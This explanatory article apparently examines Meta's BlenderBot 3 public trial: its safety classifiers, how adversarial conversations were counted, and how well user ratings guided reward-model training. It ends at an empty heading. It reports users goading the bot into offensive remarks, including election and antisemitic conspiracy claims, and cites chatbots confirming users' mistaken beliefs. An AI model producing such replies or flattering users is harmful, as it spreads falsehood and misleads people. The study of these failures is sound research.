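# BlenderBot 3x: what Meta learned from public conversations with its chatbot

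## BlenderBot 3 and its public trial

BlenderBot 3x is a chatbot that researchers at Meta presented in June 2023. It is a retrained version of BlenderBot 3, which Meta had put on a public website in August 2022 so that adults in the United States could talk to it and rate its replies. Xu, Ju and colleagues used those conversations and ratings to train the new version, as they describe in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Meta also released the conversations for other researchers to study.

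Earlier chatbots of this kind had learned mostly from crowdworkers, people whom researchers pay online to write or label messages. Visitors to the BlenderBot website were organic users, meaning they came by choice and without pay. Many chatted in good faith, but others insulted the bot or tried to trick it into saying something offensive. By the paper's measure, about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. Much of the research focused on how to learn from the sincere visitors without also learning from the hostile ones.

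### The chatbot

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and its size is measured by how many it has. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model trains on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of examples that resemble its intended use. BlenderBot 3 was intended for conversation, and Meta fine-tuned it largely on data from crowdworkers.

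Meta released the model in three sizes, with 3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, according to *BlenderBot 3*, the project page on ParlAI, Meta's platform for dialogue research. Meta built the 175B version on OPT-175B, a general language model it had already released, and put this version on the website. Anyone could download the 3B version, which has a different pretrained base, but Meta shared the 175B version, which needs 384 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, only on request. Xu and colleagues compared most of their training methods on the 3B model because they could run many experiments on it efficiently, then applied the most promising one to the 175B model.

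Like its predecessor, described in ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, BlenderBot 3 also had internet search and a long-term memory. Before answering, the system could run a web search and add the results to the model's input, so a reply about last night's match did not have to rely on months-old training data. It could also write short statements about the user or its own persona, store them, and retrieve them later in the conversation or on another visit. Meta trained the model on each of these sub-tasks, using special markers in the input to indicate which one to perform.

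Meta AI reported in its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that human judges rated the new bot 31 percent higher overall than BlenderBot 2 and found it factually wrong 47 percent less often. The company conceded that the bot was "certainly not at a human level" and still went off topic or contradicted itself.

### Why Meta wanted conversations with the public

Crowdworkers chat with a model as a paid task, usually under instructions and often on a topic that a researcher has chosen. Someone who opens a chatbot out of curiosity may bring up quite different things. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that a model trained only on conversations with crowdworkers may be poorly prepared for the people who end up using it, and that safety defences that work against paid testers may fail against the public. They see no good substitute for releasing the system publicly and observing how people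 use it.

The launch partly bears this out. Many conversations turned to divisive political issues, or to Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Few people designing a crowdworker task would have thought to include questions about the chief executive. But Xu and colleagues also describe a small trial before the launch, in which Meta found visitors through advertisements. Those visitors talked far less about politics and Meta, and they set off the safety classifier less often. Xu and colleagues connect the change to press coverage and social media posts, which began only after the launch. How real users behave in a trial therefore depends partly on how they heard about it, and some of the conversations Meta collected came from people who had just read a news story about the bot.

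Organic users also have drawbacks as teachers. They may care more about the conversation than paid workers do but still not enough to rate it, and some will deliberately feed the system abuse. Meta's researchers knew this before they began. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016, was the obvious precedent. It produced Holocaust denial and misogyny, and Microsoft hurriedly withdrew it. BlenderBot 3 produced offensive replies within days. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, called them painful to see but defended the demo as a necessary step towards robust systems. Fortune (2022) compared the bot with Tay and called Meta's position "fair enough", because few people would want a company to fully release a bot that still talked like that.

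### A visit to the website

Visitors first had to accept the terms of use. They had to be over 18, acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment only and might say false or offensive things, and promise not to deliberately provoke it into offensive statements. They also agreed not to share personal information such as names and phone numbers in the chat, and to let Meta release selected conversations for research. The rule against provocation was somewhat at odds with one stated purpose of the trial, collecting the bot's failures, because provocation is a good way to find them.

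The chat looked like an ordinary messaging screen. A banner at the top warned that the model had problems and that feedback could help improve it, and a checkbox let users choose whether to share the conversation. Both stayed visible throughout. Each of the bot's answers had thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons next to it.

When a user gave a message a thumbs down, a menu of reasons opened: the message was off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like, or bad in some other way. The user could then explain the problem in free text, and the bot apologized and tried to continue the conversation. Xu and colleagues trained on the thumbs up and thumbs down ratings and the menu choices, but not the free text.

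Other controls helped explain the system. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) describe a window called "Why This Message", which opened when the user clicked on one of the bot's replies and showed how the system had arrived at it, for example through a search result or a stored memory. A "look inside" page listed the bot's stored memories about the user and itself. Users could also press a button for a new topic. System notes in the chat, written in a different voice from the bot's, taught users how to find these features.

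Behrooz and colleagues, who also worked at Meta, tested this interface on 40 people in 90-minute sessions. Each participant chatted for 10 to 20 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. Half of them saw a simple abstract face on the screen. The face raised the bot's average score for emotional awareness from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5, the only statistically clear difference. The bot's score for being engaging rose from 3.2 to 3.8, which is borderline with groups of twenty. In the interviews, most participants said the face had made no difference to them.

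The interviews also revealed a problem with the rating buttons. People have to stop chatting to rate a message, and someone who is enjoying the conversation has little reason to do that. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," one participant said, adding that any evaluating would have to wait until afterwards. Behrooz and colleagues suggest that better conversations may attract fewer ratings. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from interview remarks. The questionnaire results pointed slightly the other way: participants who saw the face found the bot more engaging and also said they were a little more willing to give feedback, though that second difference could easily be chance. Still, users of the public site gave a thumbs up or down to only around 4 percent of the bot's messages, so a missing rating is very weak evidence about the quality of a reply.

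### The safety layers

Meta's first defence against offensive replies was the model's training. The fine-tuning data included conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots, and SaFeRDialogues, a dataset with examples of how to respond gracefully when someone objects to an unsafe remark. This training makes bad replies rarer but doesn't rule them out. ParlAI had already advised people to run BlenderBot 2 behind an additional safety layer, even though it had proved safer than the original BlenderBot in tests.

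BlenderBot 3 had several such layers. The main one was a safety classifier, a model trained on labeled examples to sort text into two categories, safe and unsafe. Next came a list of keywords, which can catch known slurs that the classifier misses, but not abuse written in ordinary words. A further check looked for special topics, subjects on which a freely generated reply could do harm even if the user had raised them politely. When any of these checks flagged a problem, the system replaced the model's reply with a prepared one that changed the subject.

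The system checked the user's message when it arrived and the bot's reply before showing it. Checking only the reply would miss cases where the context makes a harmless phrase offensive, such as "I completely agree" after a racist joke.

When the classifier fired, a system note told the user that the bot was avoiding an unsafe topic, and the user could click on the preceding message to learn more. The sudden change of subject could still be irritating. Meta AI acknowledged at the launch that avoiding sensitive topics could make the bot seem off topic or dull, and said it would accept that for the sake of safety. Some users may therefore have clicked thumbs-down for "off topic" on replies where the safety system was working as Meta intended.

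The first public figures covered ratings that Meta had collected from a quarter of participants by 8 August 2022. These users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate, or fewer than 300. The figure may understate how often the bot was offensive, because it counts only reported messages, and users who deliberately provoked offensive remarks had no particular reason to report them.

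### Retraining in batches

Meta's announcement called BlenderBot 3 a chatbot that "improves its skills and safety over time", but this did not mean that the bot learned from each conversation as it happened. When a user gave a reply a thumbs down, the model's parameters stayed the same for that user and for the next visitor. The long-term memory may have added to the confusion, since a bot that remembers a user's dog seems to be learning. But the system stored memories as text that it could add to the model's input, without changing the model itself.

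Meta planned to collect conversations over a long period, retrain the model on them in one large batch, put the new version on the website and then repeat the process. ParlAI promised data and new models only once Meta had collected enough conversations and assessed their quality and safety. The delay gave researchers time to pay crowdworkers to check a sample of the messages and to look for users whose ratings were unreliable. If the bot had learned live, a group of determined users could have changed its behaviour within hours. The drawback was that someone who reported a silly answer in August 2022 would have waited months for any benefit. Xu and colleagues completed the cycle once. They put the retrained model on the public site and compared organic users' ratings of it with ratings of the old one, over 957 conversations in all.

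BlenderBot 3 went online on 5 August 2022. Xu and colleagues published their paper in June 2023, but their experiments used only data collected up to 17 November 2022. Those 15 weeks or so produced 227,637 conversations, all from users who had agreed to share them. The data that Meta released with the paper cover a longer period and contain over 353,000 conversations. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), who used the released data in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, give the collection period as August 2022 to January 2023. Their 6.2 million messages match the total that Xu and colleagues report for the whole collection, so the release probably covers about six months.

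The conversations may be unevenly spread across the 15 weeks. Meta said on 8 August, three days after the launch, that it had already collected 70,000 conversations. That figure may include conversations that users chose not to share, so it is not exactly comparable with the 227,637 in the experimental data. If the two are roughly comparable, though, about a third of the experimental data dates from the first few days, when news coverage was at its height and many visitors had come to see whether the bot would insult Mark Zuckerberg. Data collection also ended 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so most users had probably never talked to a large language model before.

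## How many conversations were adversarial

Xu and colleagues report that around 70% of participants had ordinary two-way conversations, while the other 30% were adversarial or sent toxic messages. But the underlying figures count conversations rather than participants. The researchers used a safety classifier to sort the 227,637 conversations in their experimental data into standard and adversarial groups. If the classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages in a conversation, they counted it as adversarial. This gave 60,128 adversarial conversations, or 26%. These were slightly longer than the others and contained 29% of all human messages, which is closer to the reported 30%.

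The share of visitors who were hostile could be quite different from the share of conversations that were. One person could hold any number of conversations, so a few people who kept returning to abuse the bot would raise the count. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a companion study on filtering out bad data, that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. Meta AI had already noticed that, among the bot's earliest visitors, people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. If that holds across visits as well as within a single chat, hostile visitors probably made up less than a quarter of all visitors.

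### What the classifier counted

Meta used the same classifier to screen messages on the public site. It had trained the classifier on toxic comments from Wikipedia and on messages that crowdworkers wrote to get past chatbots' defences. The classifier checked the bot's messages as well as the user's, so the flagged messages could include some from the bot.

Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary" and don't expect it to separate the two kinds of conversation exactly. They use "adversarial" for people who test what the bot can do as well as for people who routinely send offensive messages, but Meta trained the classifier to detect unsafe language rather than bad intent. It may therefore miss someone who politely steers the bot towards a conspiracy theory, and it might flag several messages from someone who wants to talk seriously about racism.

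The 5% cut-off also matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues repeated the count with lower ones, and the adversarial share nearly doubled:

| Flagged messages needed | Adversarial conversations | Share of conversations | Share of human messages | Average length (adversarial / standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 60,128 | 26% | 29% | 25 / 22 messages |
| More than 2% | 94,513 | 42% | 54% | 29 / 18 messages |
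| More than 1% | 106,908 | 47% | 65% | 31 / 16 messages |

The share of conversations that were adversarial could be reported as a quarter or almost half, depending on the cut-off. At the lowest cut-off, the adversarial conversations contain about two thirds of everything users wrote.

The last column helps explain the increase. With a cut-off of 1%, a single flag makes any conversation of fewer than 100 messages adversarial, and a long conversation has more chances to get one. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages. A harmless chat of 31 messages would then have about a 27% chance (1 − 0.99³¹) of getting at least one flag and so counting as adversarial. For a chat of 16 messages, the chance would be about 15%.

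The 5% cut-off is much less sensitive to this. A 31-message chat then needs two flags, and on the same assumption a harmless chat of that length would get them only about 4% of the time. (The calculation treats the mistakes as independent, but a classifier that misreads a topic will probably misread it several times in a row.) One flag is still enough in a chat of 19 messages or fewer, so a visitor who swore once counts as adversarial if the chat lasted ten messages but not if it lasted 25.

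Mistakes by the classifier are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because long conversations also give people more opportunities to be rude. Someone had to read the messages to find out how much real hostility each group contained.

### What crowdworkers saw in the messages

Crowdworkers judged about 13,000 individual messages from users and the bot. Three people labeled each message as good or bad and gave a reason if it was bad, and the majority decided. These are the results with the 5% cut-off:

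| Judgement | Human, standard | Human, adversarial | Bot, standard | Bot, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75.4% | 45.5% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Ignores the last message | 9.1% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Nonsensical | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Off topic | 4.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Repetitive | 1.8% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

The classifier detected a real difference, since users' messages were almost five times as likely to be inappropriate in the adversarial group as in the standard group. But even in the adversarial group, 77% of them were not inappropriate, and nearly half were good. Many of these conversations must have mixed abuse with ordinary chat, so discarding them all would also mean losing a lot of usable text. In the much larger standard group, 4.8% of the 1.7 million human messages were inappropriate, which works out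 to about a third of all inappropriate human messages.

In conversations where the classifier flagged no more than 1% of messages, crowdworkers found 2.6% of human messages inappropriate. Most of these conversations can't have had any flags, so the classifier was missing some abuse, at least by the crowdworkers' standards. (Meta later retrained it on labeled messages from the trial.) Another 46,780 conversations count as adversarial at a 1% cut-off but standard at 5%, and the published figures suggest that roughly 7% of the human messages in them were inappropriate. The rate therefore rises from under 3% to 7% to 23% as flags become more frequent, which looks more like a continuous range of behaviour than two distinct types of conversation.

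Even in standard conversations, 85.5% of the bot's messages were rated good, compared with 75.4% of people's. Some of this gap is probably due to how crowdworkers judged messages, since they often marked people down for ignoring the bot's last message. Meta had trained the bot to answer what people said and stay on the subject, while visitors were free to ignore its questions or change the topic.

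### Whether users provoked the bot's failures

The bot was about four times as likely to say something inappropriate in an adversarial conversation as in a non-adversarial one. (The table gives 2.4%, but one passage of the paper gives 2.2%.) Xu and colleagues conclude that the bot sent most of its unsafe messages to users who goaded it or were toxic themselves, which made it more likely to be toxic too.

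Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages but, by the crowdworkers' labels, around 62% of the inappropriate ones, so it is about right to say that most inappropriate messages occurred there. The 62% estimate comes from a small sample of about 6,200 bot messages that users had left unrated, of which 1.1%, or roughly 70, were labeled inappropriate. Even so, the fourfold difference in the rate of inappropriate messages between adversarial and other conversations is unlikely to be due to chance.

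It is harder to say whether the users caused the failures, because averages over two groups of conversations don't show which side started the trouble. The bot may have said something offensive first and received an insult in return. Topics such as race or religion could also have led both sides to say offensive things without either trying to provoke the other.

The bot's other faults were also more common in adversarial conversations. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that such conversations are difficult to handle. That may be right, but people could also have become rude out of frustration with a bot that talked nonsense. The safety system's changes of subject may have added to the recorded faults, since a crowdworker could reasonably mark them as off topic or as ignoring the user.

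Better evidence for provocation comes from a test that Meta AI had run on the 175B model without its outer safety layers. The researchers chose the incoming messages themselves, so the model's replies couldn't have prompted them. They then checked the replies with a safety classifier, a list of forbidden words and Perspective API, an outside service that scores text for toxicity. At least one of the three flagged 1.1% of the replies to safe messages, 21.7% of the replies to unsafe messages, and 27.8% of the replies to unsafe messages written to trick a chatbot. What people write to this model can therefore greatly affect its replies. The public never used the model without those safety layers, so the percentages don't apply to the website, but unsafe messages probably made flagged replies more likely there too.

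The same pattern appears in newer chatbots. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Perplexity shared through public links. On all five services, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 (1 would mean that the two always rose together). They write that toxic users "elicit" toxic responses, but their correlations have the same weakness as the BlenderBot figures. A story with violent dialogue, for instance, could raise the toxicity scores of both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

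Provocation can't explain all of the bot's inappropriate remarks. Nearly 40% of the estimated total came from standard conversations, because there were so many of those conversations. The difference between the groups doesn't show up in users' own reports, which marked about 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate in both. This is one reason to be careful with ratings from adversarial users.

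### The press and the advertising test

Xu and colleagues think publicity and the design of the website greatly affected the share of adversarial conversations. As evidence, they point to the small pre-launch trial with visitors from advertisements, where they report far fewer of them but give no numbers.

The press coverage fits part of this account. BlenderBot 3 went online on a Friday, and by the following Monday Bloomberg (2022) was reporting that the bot claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, described similar replies the same day, including doubt about whether Joe Biden was president. Anyone who read these stories and then visited the site had a good idea of what to try. According to The Conversation, reporters around the world also tested the bot, immediately asking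 it about Facebook, and the question "Any thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?" got the answer that his company exploits people for money.

The news stories also have little to do with the paper's measure. The question in that exchange is polite, and a conversation made up of such questions would most likely count as standard. Reporters select the most striking replies, so their stories confirm that the bot failed in public but can't show how often it failed or how many visitors were hostile.

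Figures from before the launch make the publicity explanation less convincing. In its technical report on BlenderBot 3, Meta AI describes early conversations with visitors recruited through a "limited ad push". Crowdworkers rated 69% of these visitors' messages good and 31% bad. They called 42% of the bad messages, or about 13% of all the visitors' messages, rude or inappropriate. After the launch, when newspapers were widely reporting the bot's mistakes, 66% of human messages were rated good and 10% inappropriate.

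On this measure, the early visitors were no politer than the later ones, but the comparison is rough. The two papers may not describe exactly the same test visitors, and the crowdworkers in the earlier study chose from a slightly different list of reasons. Xu and colleagues also base their claim partly on the classifier, which may have flagged messages less often when people avoided politics. Publicity probably changed what people talked about, but it is less certain that it made them much more hostile. Counting the inappropriate messages on each day of the trial would test this better than either comparison.

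### Games and friendly faces

Xu and colleagues illustrate the influence of design with LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game in which players talk to characters run by a dialogue model. They say that most players behaved well because the game asked them to play a character and scored them for doing it convincingly. According to *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020), the game gave each player a character and a setting, such as a thief in a village. A model compared each of the player's lines with a large set of other possible lines and awarded more stars for a better fit with the scene. Players collected points and badges and could compare their totals on a leaderboard. More than 13,000 people took part, and like the visitors in BlenderBot's early trial, they came through advertisements.

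In 83.7% of the episodes players scored above 6, the lowest possible total for a full set of six turns, though a single extra star was enough to do so. The score measures acting rather than politeness. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers who had played the same roles for pay, and "kills" about five times as often, but they also used "smiles" 13 times as often and "hug" nearly four times as often. A threat may be entirely appropriate from a player acting as a thief, so BlenderBot's safety classifier would have given a misleading count here.

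Another difference is that LIGHT's characters could only choose from lines that researchers had checked in advance for offensive language, while BlenderBot composed its own replies. Players therefore had little chance of goading LIGHT's characters into saying something worth posting online, as they could with BlenderBot. The game may well have encouraged better behaviour, but there is no way to tell whether the scores or the checked lines were responsible without a version that lacked the scores or let the characters compose their own replies.

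Xu and colleagues also cite the interface study by Behrooz and colleagues as evidence that a friendly face can help bring about friendly conversations. Half of the 40 participants in that study saw the abstract face, which clearly raised only the bot's score for emotional awareness. Several other averages were higher with the face, but not by enough to rule out chance:

| Rating out of 5 | Without face | With face | p-value |
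|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional awareness | 2.5 | 3.5 | well below 0.01 |
| Engagingness | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| Coherence | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| Wish to chat again | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.09 |
| Humanlikeness | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.10 |
| Offensiveness | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Friendliness | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.32 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the face had no effect. Behrooz and colleagues compared 13 ratings, including six not shown here or only partly related to the conversation, such as the usefulness of the page with the bot's memories. With that many comparisons, one p-value of 0.05 would not be surprising even if the face had no effect. Only the emotional awareness result, not the engagingness result, remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

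More importantly, the study asked people what they thought of the bot but didn't measure how they treated it. Adding a face barely changed even how friendly they found it. Participants received $100 each and thought aloud as they chatted while researchers listened, so few were likely to abuse the bot, with or without a face on the screen.

Twenty people per group would also be far too few to detect a change in hostility. Suppose a face halved the share of adversarial conversations, from 26% to 13%. An experiment would need around 145 users in each group, with one conversation each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The public website had more than enough visitors for that. Showing the face to a random half of them would have tested the claim directly.

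### How this compares with chatbots since

Later measurements generally show less toxicity, though they count it differently. Yan and colleagues collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 and ran two automatic detectors on them. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, found toxic user messages in 9.7% of the conversations, and OpenAI's moderation tool found them in 6.8%. Counting toxic chatbot replies as well raises the figures to 10.6% and 9.4%.

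Yan and colleagues count a conversation if it contains any toxic content. That is much closer to the 1% cut-off, under which 47% of BlenderBot's conversations were adversarial, so these numbers should be compared with 47% rather than 26%. The gap then looks very large, but some of it is due to length. The newer conversations average about nine messages, counting both sides, against 23 for BlenderBot, so there are fewer messages that could be flagged.

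Comparing single messages avoids the problem of length. The detectors marked 2.9% to 4.1% of user messages in the newer collection as toxic, while crowdworkers found 10.3% of the messages to BlenderBot inappropriate. However, one set was rated by software and the other by people, and "inappropriate" may cover more than "toxic". Yan and colleagues also cite two other large collections, both checked with OpenAI's tool. It flagged 3.1% of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website for trying out different models, and 6.1% in WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their chat logs. BlenderBot's users were probably ruder than any of these groups, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the messages were rated in different ways.

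There are good reasons to expect a difference. Yan and colleagues could only collect conversations that people had chosen to publish through a link, and most people would hesitate to publish a conversation in which they abused a chatbot. Many of the newer users also wanted something from the chatbot, most often information, followed at some distance by technical help. BlenderBot offered conversation for its own sake, and one obvious way to entertain oneself was to see whether it would say something outrageous.

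Even among the newer services, how people use a service seems to affect how often they send toxic messages. On Perplexity, which people mainly use as a search engine, only 1.7% to 3.7% of conversations contained toxic user messages, compared with 7.1% to 11.0% on Grok. Ju and colleagues had warned that trolls would probably behave differently from one deployment to another, as they had with Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Xiaoice, and that the best method for filtering them out might also differ.

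## How far users' ratings could be trusted

Xu and colleagues report that only 31% of users of the BlenderBot website gave a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Just 19% of conversations contain a rating, and those have two or three on average.

The paper's tables give slightly different rates of likes and dislikes per message. In the table of overall statistics, users liked 2.26% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2.2%. The table that compares users' ratings with crowdworkers' labels lists 51,338 likes (1.9%) and 55,798 dislikes (2.0%). In both tables, users rated around 4% of messages. The comparison table is the better guide to the ratings' reliability because crowdworkers checked samples of the messages it counts.

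People in adversarial conversations rated the bot's messages even less often. In the overall statistics, they rated 3.1% of messages, compared with 5.0% in standard conversations, although the bot gave them more bad replies.

These rates are still high compared with those of later products. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations, which Nam and colleagues attributed to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. BlenderBot's visitors were probably more willing to give ratings because they had come to try a research demo that openly asked for feedback.

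### The check against crowdworkers

To find out what the ratings were worth, Xu and colleagues gave crowdworkers a sample of messages that users had already rated. As before, a majority of three decided. The sample covered all 2,272 messages that users had marked inappropriate, and between 1,390 and 2,965 from each of the other groups of rated messages. The table gives the share of replies that crowdworkers judged good, with conversations split at the 5% cut-off:

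| User's rating | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs down: other | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Users' ratings were informative, but only weakly. When each reason for a thumbs down is weighted by how often users chose it, crowdworkers would have called about 49% of all disliked replies good. If Meta had trained the bot to avoid every disliked reply, about half of those training examples would have been wrong by this standard. A thumbs up was more reliable, since crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of liked replies, but they also approved of 82.5% of unrated ones, so it adds less information than the first figure might suggest.

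A thumbs down is more useful as a hint about which replies to check. Crowdworkers judged about 51% of disliked replies bad, compared with 17.5% of unrated ones, so paying people to check disliked replies finds about three times as many failures for the same money. Around 6,700 of the roughly 23,000 messages that Meta had crowdworkers label were replies that users had disliked.

Users' ratings caught only a small share of the bot's bad replies. If the crowdworkers were right, nearly half a million replies were bad, and users gave a thumbs down to about 6% of them. Users also seem to have missed most of the offensive replies. Crowdworkers called 1.1% of unrated replies inappropriate, which would be about 29,000 messages, while users marked only 2,272.

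All of this treats crowdworkers as the standard, but they were reading someone else's conversation and may not have known what that person wanted or whether a claim was true. The menu on the website, reproduced in Meta AI's technical report, had "Nonsensical / Incorrect" as a single option. A user who noticed that the bot had got a film's date wrong would probably have picked it, while a crowdworker who didn't know the film would have seen a sensible reply. The published crowdworker results don't include factual error as a reason. This may be why crowdworkers disagreed with users more often about "nonsensical" replies than about "off topic" ones, which anyone can check by reading the conversation. Some of the apparently false thumbs-downs were therefore probably correct.

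Xu and colleagues take the high rate of disagreement as a sign of how hard it is for people to judge conversation at all.

An outside reader can also judge a conversation better than the user who took part in it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They were presumably sincere, but someone who enjoys having a mistaken belief confirmed is a poor judge of the reply's quality, so more honest raters wouldn't solve the problem.

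### Rude users and false ratings

People who abused the bot mostly did not give it false ratings as well. Of the replies that users in adversarial conversations marked inappropriate, crowdworkers judged 50.0% good, compared with 44.0% in standard conversations. With the lower cut-off of 1%, the difference disappears (45.6% against 46.1%). When users in adversarial conversations called a reply off topic or nonsensical, crowdworkers agreed with them slightly more often than with other users, though partly because the bot gave more bad replies in those conversations.

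Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. Toxic talk and false feedback are therefore separate problems. Someone who swears at a chatbot can still be right that its last answer made no sense, and a polite visitor can click the wrong button or jokingly report a harmless reply. If Meta had thrown out every rating from an adversarial conversation, it would have lost many sincere ratings and kept many mistaken ones from other conversations. Removing unreliable raters requires examining the ratings themselves, as Meta's filtering method does.

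A thumbs up was a more reliable sign of a good reply in standard conversations than in adversarial ones. In standard conversations, 15.2% of unrated replies were bad, compared with 8.3% of liked ones. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 23.4% and 19.1%. Some users in adversarial conversations may have liked replies because they were offensive, which would make their likes a poor source of examples for the chatbot to imitate.

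### Training a reward model

Because users rated so few replies, Meta trained a reward model to fill in the missing ratings. This classifier predicts whether people would call a message good or bad, and Meta later used its predictions to retrain the chatbot.

Xu and colleagues had two main sources of training data. The first was 94,428 thumbs up and thumbs down ratings that users gave the bot's messages. (The researchers don't explain why this is fewer than the roughly 107,000 in their comparison table.) The second was 22,928 messages, some written by people and some by the bot, that crowdworkers had labeled. The researchers used 84% of each set for training, 8% for validation and 8% for testing. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 400 million parameters on different combinations of the data.

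The test used only messages from the public trial that three crowdworkers had all labeled the same way. Requiring agreement makes the correct answers more certain but removes borderline cases, so the reward model would probably be less accurate on ordinary messages. A separate test used a public dataset, written by crowdworkers for safety research, to measure how well each version distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones.

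| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings without unreliable raters | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Users' ratings produced a classifier with 80.7% accuracy, even though they match crowdworkers' judgements only about 70% of the time by the earlier figures. This is possible because a classifier learns what tens of thousands of examples have in common, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out. Leaving out the difficult cases also helped.

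About 69% of all the messages that crowdworkers labeled were good. If the test set had a similar mix, a program that always answered "good" would have scored about 69%, and the 80.7% scored by users' ratings would be only about 12 points better.

Combining users' ratings with crowdworkers' labels gave the best score, but it was only 0.4 percentage points higher than with crowdworkers' labels alone. The test set can't have contained more than about 1,830 messages, so the difference is seven messages at most and could easily be chance. On the safety test, adding users' ratings lowered accuracy by almost three points, perhaps because users gave no thumbs down to many offensive replies.

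Meta chose the version in the last row for most of its later experiments. That version was slightly less accurate on good and bad replies but much better on safety, although the 98.2% is somewhat inflated because the training data included other examples from the dataset used for the safety test. A larger model with 3 billion parameters did only slightly better on both tests and was slower.

### How many free ratings a paid label was worth

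Xu and colleagues also trained the reward model on increasing numbers of crowdworker labels, with and without about 80,000 ratings from users. These are some of the results on validation data:

| Messages labeled by crowdworkers | Without users' ratings | With users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.7% |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 5,793 | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% |
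| 11,587 | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% |

Crowdworkers' labels for 1,931 messages gave better results than all of the roughly 80,000 ratings from users. But three crowdworkers usually judged each message, so the labels drew on nearly 6,000 judgements.

Users' ratings helped most when there were few paid labels. Adding them to the first 1,931 paid labels raised accuracy by 1.3 points, about as much as another 1,400 paid labels would have if accuracy rose steadily between the label counts tested. With 7,724 or more paid labels, the ratings made almost no difference. Free ratings are a reasonable start for a project that can't pay for labels.

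The public trial was still important to the reward model, because it supplied the messages that the crowdworkers labeled. The visitors' conversations were more useful to the reward model than their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to users' ratings. Crowdworkers supplied the correct answers for the test, so a model trained on other crowdworkers' labels had learned from people who followed the same instructions. Nearly a third of the messages crowdworkers labeled were written by humans, and users never rated human-written messages. If the test set had a similar mix, a model trained only on users' ratings had to judge human-written messages without having seen ratings for any.

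Users' ratings are much more useful when the aim is to predict what users themselves will click. Hong and colleagues tested 26 language models on 1,000 liked and 1,000 disliked replies from the Chinese assistant. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, predicted the user's rating correctly 75.3% of the time but recognized only 61.5% of the disliked replies. A smaller model that they trained on about 17,000 user ratings was only slightly better overall, at 77.2%, but recognized 72.4% of the disliked replies.

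*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives similar evidence from a live chatbot. Its reward model was trained on "Love" reactions, which users also gave only rarely. Over ten updates of the chatbot, the model's predictions closely tracked how often users later left that reaction (a correlation of 0.95). But used alone, the model would mainly have rewarded a positive tone, so the developers combined it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Ratings can be a good guide to what users will like even when they don't reliably show which replies are true or safe.

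### Complaints in users' own words

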